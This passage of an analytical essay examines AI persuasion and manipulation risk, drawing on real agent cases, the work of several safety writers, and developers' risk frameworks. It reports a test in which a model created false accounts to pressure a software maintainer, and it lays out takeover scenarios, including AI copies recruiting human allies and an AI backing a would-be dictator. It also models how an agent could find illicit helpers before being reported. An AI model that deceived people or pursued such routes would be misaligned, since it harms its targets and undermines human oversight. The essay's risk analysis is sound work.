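This influence was deliberate, and the project's staff had set the goal. The agents had no reputation and few contacts, and they needed a human volunteer to run the event in the park. Many of the people who had heard about the event were already following the project online, where anyone could watch the agents work. People may have come because it was the first event of its kind, in which case a tenth might attract fewer.

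### Agents that hire people

An AI agent that can pay people doesn't need to interest them. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents post paid errands. Within weeks, by the site's own count, hundreds of thousands of people had offered their services, but there were few jobs for them. A reporter for *Wired* tried to find work there for two days and earned nothing. Several of the tasks were publicity for AI companies, so the agents posting them were passing on their owners' wishes.

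That spring, Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run real businesses, gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco to run at a profit. Luna found painters and a builder online, told them what to do and paid them. It then advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people.

These cases support the premise of Access, because people accepted instructions from software and did physical work for it. But Luna relied on Andon Labs, which held the lease, supplied the money and legally employed the shop's staff, so the workers had a company they could sue if they weren't paid. Luna hired no more people because it needed only a few and Andon Labs controlled the budget. RentAHuman was short of agents that had money and something useful to spend it on.

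### False accounts in a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI models that had internet access and their usual cyber safeguards switched off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved in "novel and potentially deceptive" ways. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created false accounts to pressure its maintainer. This resembled the XZ case, in which accounts pressed the maintainer to accept Jia Tan's help.

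The Institute had given the model its task but had not told it to deceive an outsider. The influence was deliberate in that the model chose it as a means to an end, but nobody had directed it at this person. The Institute says no harm resulted.

In October 2026 the Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes researchers' replays of the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave differently when they think they are not being tested. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

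Of these cases, this one is the closest to what writers on AI risk have in mind, because the model itself initiated the manipulation. The campaign chatbots failed because it was hard to get people's attention, but this model needed the attention of only one person, a maintainer, who has to read what strangers send in.

| Case | Was the influence intended? | Who directed it? | Result | What limited it |
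|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o campaign | No | Users | Model restored for about six months | Shrinking audience, and OpenAI's control of the servers |
| Dublin parade | No | Nobody | Hundreds or thousands of people in the street | A correction by the police |
| Story in the park | Yes | AI Village staff set the goal | 23 guests | Few contacts and no reputation |
| Luna's shop | Yes | Andon Labs | Tradespeople and two shop staff | The owner's budget and the size of the job |
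| July 2026 test | Yes, by the model | The Institute set the task, and the model chose the method | No harm, according to the Institute | A single target, in a test |

The biggest crowd gathered because of a mistake, and people who liked a product ran the longest campaign. Both spread through channels that people already used and trusted, whereas the agents in the AI Village had to find their own guests. This fits the evidence from the midterms that getting an audience is harder than persuading one. But an agent doesn't need an audience to hire a painter or deceive a maintainer, so the difficulty of reaching one offers much less protection when the agent needs only a few particular people.

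## Arguments about agents more capable than today's

So far, AI agents have hired painters and made false accounts to pressure a maintainer. Nobody can yet test whether a far more capable agent could start with a few helpers and bring about a large outcome, so the only evidence is arguments, some much better than others.

### Superpowers and elephants

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" an AI might have. An AI with this power could talk its way out of human control and win people's support. The other five are planning, hacking, inventing technology, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom thinks an AI could start with some of these and build the rest. For example, an AI that was good at AI research could redesign itself to have better social skills.

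According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. For social manipulation, an agent would have to be substantially better than all the world's advertisers, diplomats, priests and con artists combined. Such an agent would presumably get what it wanted from people, but this follows from the definition, which is not evidence that any agent could meet it.

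The guide also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He adds that a supercomputer might have as little control over us as an elephant has over a mouse, despite the elephant's far bigger brain.

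AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't show that it will surpass people at persuasion. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 forum post, points out that persuading others, unlike proving theorems, has long helped people to have children. Evolution has probably made us fairly good at persuasion already, which leaves an AI less room to surpass us.

It is also easier to train an AI for quick persuasion than for slow persuasion. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI-testing group METR, calculated in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats between people and an AI, at $20 an hour. The developer could ask people for their opinions after each chat and train the AI on the answers. But if the AI has to learn to win someone's trust over 100 hours of contact, the same money would pay for only 50,000 examples, and each could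 take months.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary talkers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could defeat humanity without superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that around 2036 someone develops an AI that can do anything a remote worker can. Its developer could then use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Three hundred million copies would be about one for every 27 people on Earth. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet.

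In his sketch, the copies recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them well once the AIs are in charge. The allies rent property and servers in their own names, so the AIs can run where the authorities would struggle to find them. From there the AIs make money, recruit more allies and develop weapons.

The comparison with another planet overstates how safe the copies would be from us. People on another planet would have their own food and power, whereas the copies would depend on somebody's data centre until their allies had made them independent of it. Karnofsky grants that this dependence would make things harder for the copies, but he doubts it would stop them.

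More copies would also mean more speakers, but no more listeners, and few voters wanted to talk to the campaign chatbots of 2026.

Having many copies would help an agent more with work that takes patience. Jia Tan spent more than two years, mostly doing real work, to win control of a single program, and few organisations could do the same to thousands of programs at once. With 300 million copies, an agent could assign one to every important software maintainer, bank manager and laboratory technician in the world and have most of them left over. This works only if the copies cooperate against people and none exposes the others. Karnofsky explicitly assumes they would cooperate.

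### Working through a politician

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a debate about whether an AI could take over a country through a human proxy. The person who doubted this argued that there is something like an efficient market for power, and that societies, unlike software, notice new tricks and push back. The post argues in response that Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon took over countries, so a superintelligence could do so by helping someone like them. The AI could back many candidates and put more effort into those who made progress.

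The post answers the objection that these men were lucky by pointing out that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance. Such open ambition is rare in general but common among dictators, which suggests that deliberately pursuing power helps people gain it.

Backing someone who already wants to be dictator probably does help an AI, but it may still hardly ever work. If one person in 10,000 has this ambition in a country of 50 million, and the dictator always comes from this group, then 5,000 people have the ambition and one of them succeeds. Backing ten rivals for the same job doesn't give the AI ten independent chances, although a backer with influence over every serious contender might not care who wins.

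The AI would then have to keep its influence over the winning politician, who could stop taking its advice once in power. Papen thought he could control Hitler, but by August 1934 he had lost his post as vice-chancellor.

The post suggests that the first targets would be the heads of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well, and their products reach almost a billion people. One reader asked what an AI would do with its power while it still needed humans to run the economy. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up robot production, and then take over. The plan is coherent, but people would have to stay convinced for years, and in experiments the effects of AI persuasion have mostly faded within months.

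A third commenter imagines an AI as a go-between for people who would not otherwise work together. It is difficult to create common knowledge through private messages, but a trusted go-between could make it easier. If 1,000 people all trusted the same AI adviser, and knew that the others did too, it could tell each of them privately that the rest were ready to march.

### Trust without eloquence

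Barnes considers three kinds of persuasive AI, and only the first depends mainly on charm:

| AI | What it achieves with about half of people | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charismatic avatar | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have a bond with it, and it affects their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
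| Assistant | They ask its advice on things they can't check, and let it filter the information they receive | 30% |

The estimates are the probabilities she assigns to each being technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range plans. She calls them "very made-up numbers".

The assistant wins trust by being right about everyday matters that its users can check. Pujol similarly won trust with true reports, and Jia Tan with useful code. Each correct answer raises *p* in the formula *p*/*t*, which limits how often a careful listener will act. But strictly speaking, 1,000 good answers about recipes and train times don't show that an assistant would be honest about who should have access to a server, because a deceptive one would have given the same answers.

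This route also requires the least progress. Forethought rates today's systems as less persuasive than the median professional persuader, but many people already find them useful enough to ask for advice.

### Open vigilance

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if listening to others had harmed our ancestors on average, they would have evolved to stop listening. Since people depend on what others tell them, he argues, they must be reasonably good at distinguishing good information from bad, an ability he calls "open vigilance".

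People first compare a claim with what they already believe. They can still accept one that doesn't fit if it comes with a good argument or from someone who seems well informed and honest. People who are tired or distracted change their minds less, because they fall back on what they already think. Mercier says this is why attempts to brainwash prisoners in the Korean War failed. For the same reason, convincing fakes might make people stubborn rather than gullible, and they would then ignore true warnings too.

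Mercier doesn't think AI will change much, because attention is scarcer than good arguments. He expects the biggest gains to come from tailoring an argument to each listener. But people have little time for such conversations, and an argument that appeals only to one person is no use for convincing their friends. (He adds that he isn't an expert on language models.)

Barnes makes the narrower claim that evolution should have left no easy way for a short conversation with a stranger to change what people do about important matters. She makes an exception for long relationships, since friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do. Such influence is limited by the time it takes, but an AI has plenty of time.

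Since then, AI has changed people's opinions in short conversations, and its false claims seem to have been about as persuasive as its true ones. This seems to count against open vigilance, though Mercier says people check less carefully when a belief has few consequences for them, and an opinion given in a paid survey has very few. Cases with more at stake are better evidence, and some of them, such as the Kansas bank and the hoax police calls, also count against his view. A *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

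The evolutionary argument also concerns averages. Someone can gain from a lifetime of trusting others and still lose everything by misplacing that trust once, and most of a population can be sensible while one member in 10,000 is not. Mercier's argument is somewhat reassuring about mass persuasion, his main concern, but much less so about an agent that needs only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory.

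### Persuaders on the other side

Mercier also points out that honest people can use the same AI as liars. If it makes stories more engaging, reliable newspapers can use it too, and they start with a much bigger audience than fake news publishers. This is a good point about public debate, but no opponent is there to answer a private message. A technician who gets an odd request by email hears only one side, unless she asks a colleague or her own AI.

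Barnes would like people to have AI systems that filter out manipulative content. But she also sees a risk that people who fear manipulation by other groups' AIs might let in only content that fits their own group's beliefs, until communities can no longer reason together.

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between companies or governments would not protect humans if the AIs on each side worked together against them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case in which one person has millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. If nobody else had comparable systems, nobody could counter them.

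### Why people are not cats

In Cegłowski's example, Stephen Hawking can't get a cat into its carrier, however well he understands the cat. People are easier to influence than cats, partly because they have language, so a speaker can tell them about things that aren't in front of them, such as a payment next month. According to Mercier, even chimpanzees mostly ignore a human who points at something to help them find it.

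People also want things that a stranger can supply from a distance, such as money, company or a diagnosis. A speaker with something to trade can offer it without having to change what the listener wants. And people, unlike cats, work in institutions that act on messages. A bank wires money because somebody filled in a form, and the nurses in Hofling's study prepared an overdose because of a telephone call.

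Part of Cegłowski's objection still holds. A person who has firmly decided against something can end the conversation, just as the cat in his argument can walk away. Campaigns face this problem in general elections, whether they use canvassers or chatbots. In role-played tests, one person plays an AI and tries to talk its keeper into releasing it. Some keepers have given in, but they knew that no real AI would escape. Cegłowski may also be right that extra intelligence eventually stops making a speaker more persuasive.

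But Hawking needed one particular cat. If any cat would do, he could wait beside an open carrier, since some cats climb into boxes on their own.

### One helper and a hundred reports

Suppose an agent asks 10,000 people for help with something illicit, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping and a 1 in 100 chance of reporting the request. On average, the agent would get one helper and 100 reports, and its chance of finding at least one helper would be about 63%.

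How much the reports matter depends on how many it takes for somebody to stop the agent. Let *h* be the share of people who help, *r* the share who report, and *K* the number of reports that ends the campaign. Most people do neither, and we can ignore them. Of the rest, a share *r*/(*r* + *h*) report. The agent fails if the first *K* of these people are all reporters, so its chance of finding a helper in time is

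1 − (*r*/(*r* + *h*))^*K*.

This assumes that it never runs out of people to contact. The last row of the table is for an agent that spends months getting to know each person before it asks:

| Share who help | Share who report | Stopped by first report | Stopped by tenth | Stopped by hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
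| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The second and third rows match because the result depends only on the ratio of the two shares. Making a request ten times less alarming therefore has the same effect as making it ten times more attractive, except that it takes more messages.

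An agent that a single report would stop has a better chance of finding a helper if it builds trust slowly. At the rates in the top row, the slow approach has an 83% chance of finding one before the first report, and an agent that contacts people widely would have to survive about 180 reports to match that. Building trust slowly also lets the agent choose people who have access to a laboratory or a server. The one person in 10,000 who agrees to help after wide contact may have no such access, or may be a police officer pretending to cooperate.

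Contacting many people is better when nobody connects the reports or when the agent is in a hurry. Fraudsters work under these conditions and continue despite hundreds of thousands of complaints a year. Contacting many people is also fine for harmless tasks, which nobody has reason to report.

Human criminals have to choose between the two approaches because gaining someone's trust takes so many hours of work, but Karnofsky's copies would not have to. If they befriended 10,000 people at the slow approach's rates, they would get 1,000 helpers and 200 reports. They could also vary what they said to each person so that the reports looked unrelated. Defenders could respond by sharing reports, which would lower *K*. All of these rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones for requests of this kind.

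### What developers and regulators check

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four main kinds of risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the top risk level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

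Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. The criteria give a reason to leave out slow public campaigns, which other people can notice and answer, but they don't give a good one for ignoring a model that could talk one person into handing over a password, since that takes only a moment and may be impossible to undo.

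European rules have since brought the subject back. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Developers who don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

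In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, to meet the European code and a Californian law. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may work better for this risk than testing them beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations run from accounts the company can see, but it doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers and can train to be more persuasive.

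Google does have a threshold, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google also calls this threshold exploratory. The company argues against very costly protection for such a model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it, because the harm would come fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

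Google DeepMind (2026) studies the risk by randomly assigning people to a group without AI or to a model that researchers have steered either explicitly or less directly. It then measures participants' behavior as well as their beliefs.

Google and OpenAI both treat manipulation mainly as something people might use a model to do. Google classes it as misuse, so it requires extra safeguards against misuse for a model that crosses the threshold only when it releases the model to outsiders. Google has a separate level for models that might undermine human control, including inside the company, but that level is based on their stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI's category for loss of control includes a model that commits extortion or theft on its own. Neither framework sets a level for how well a model can persuade the staff who work with it, although they would be the ones to shut it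 down.
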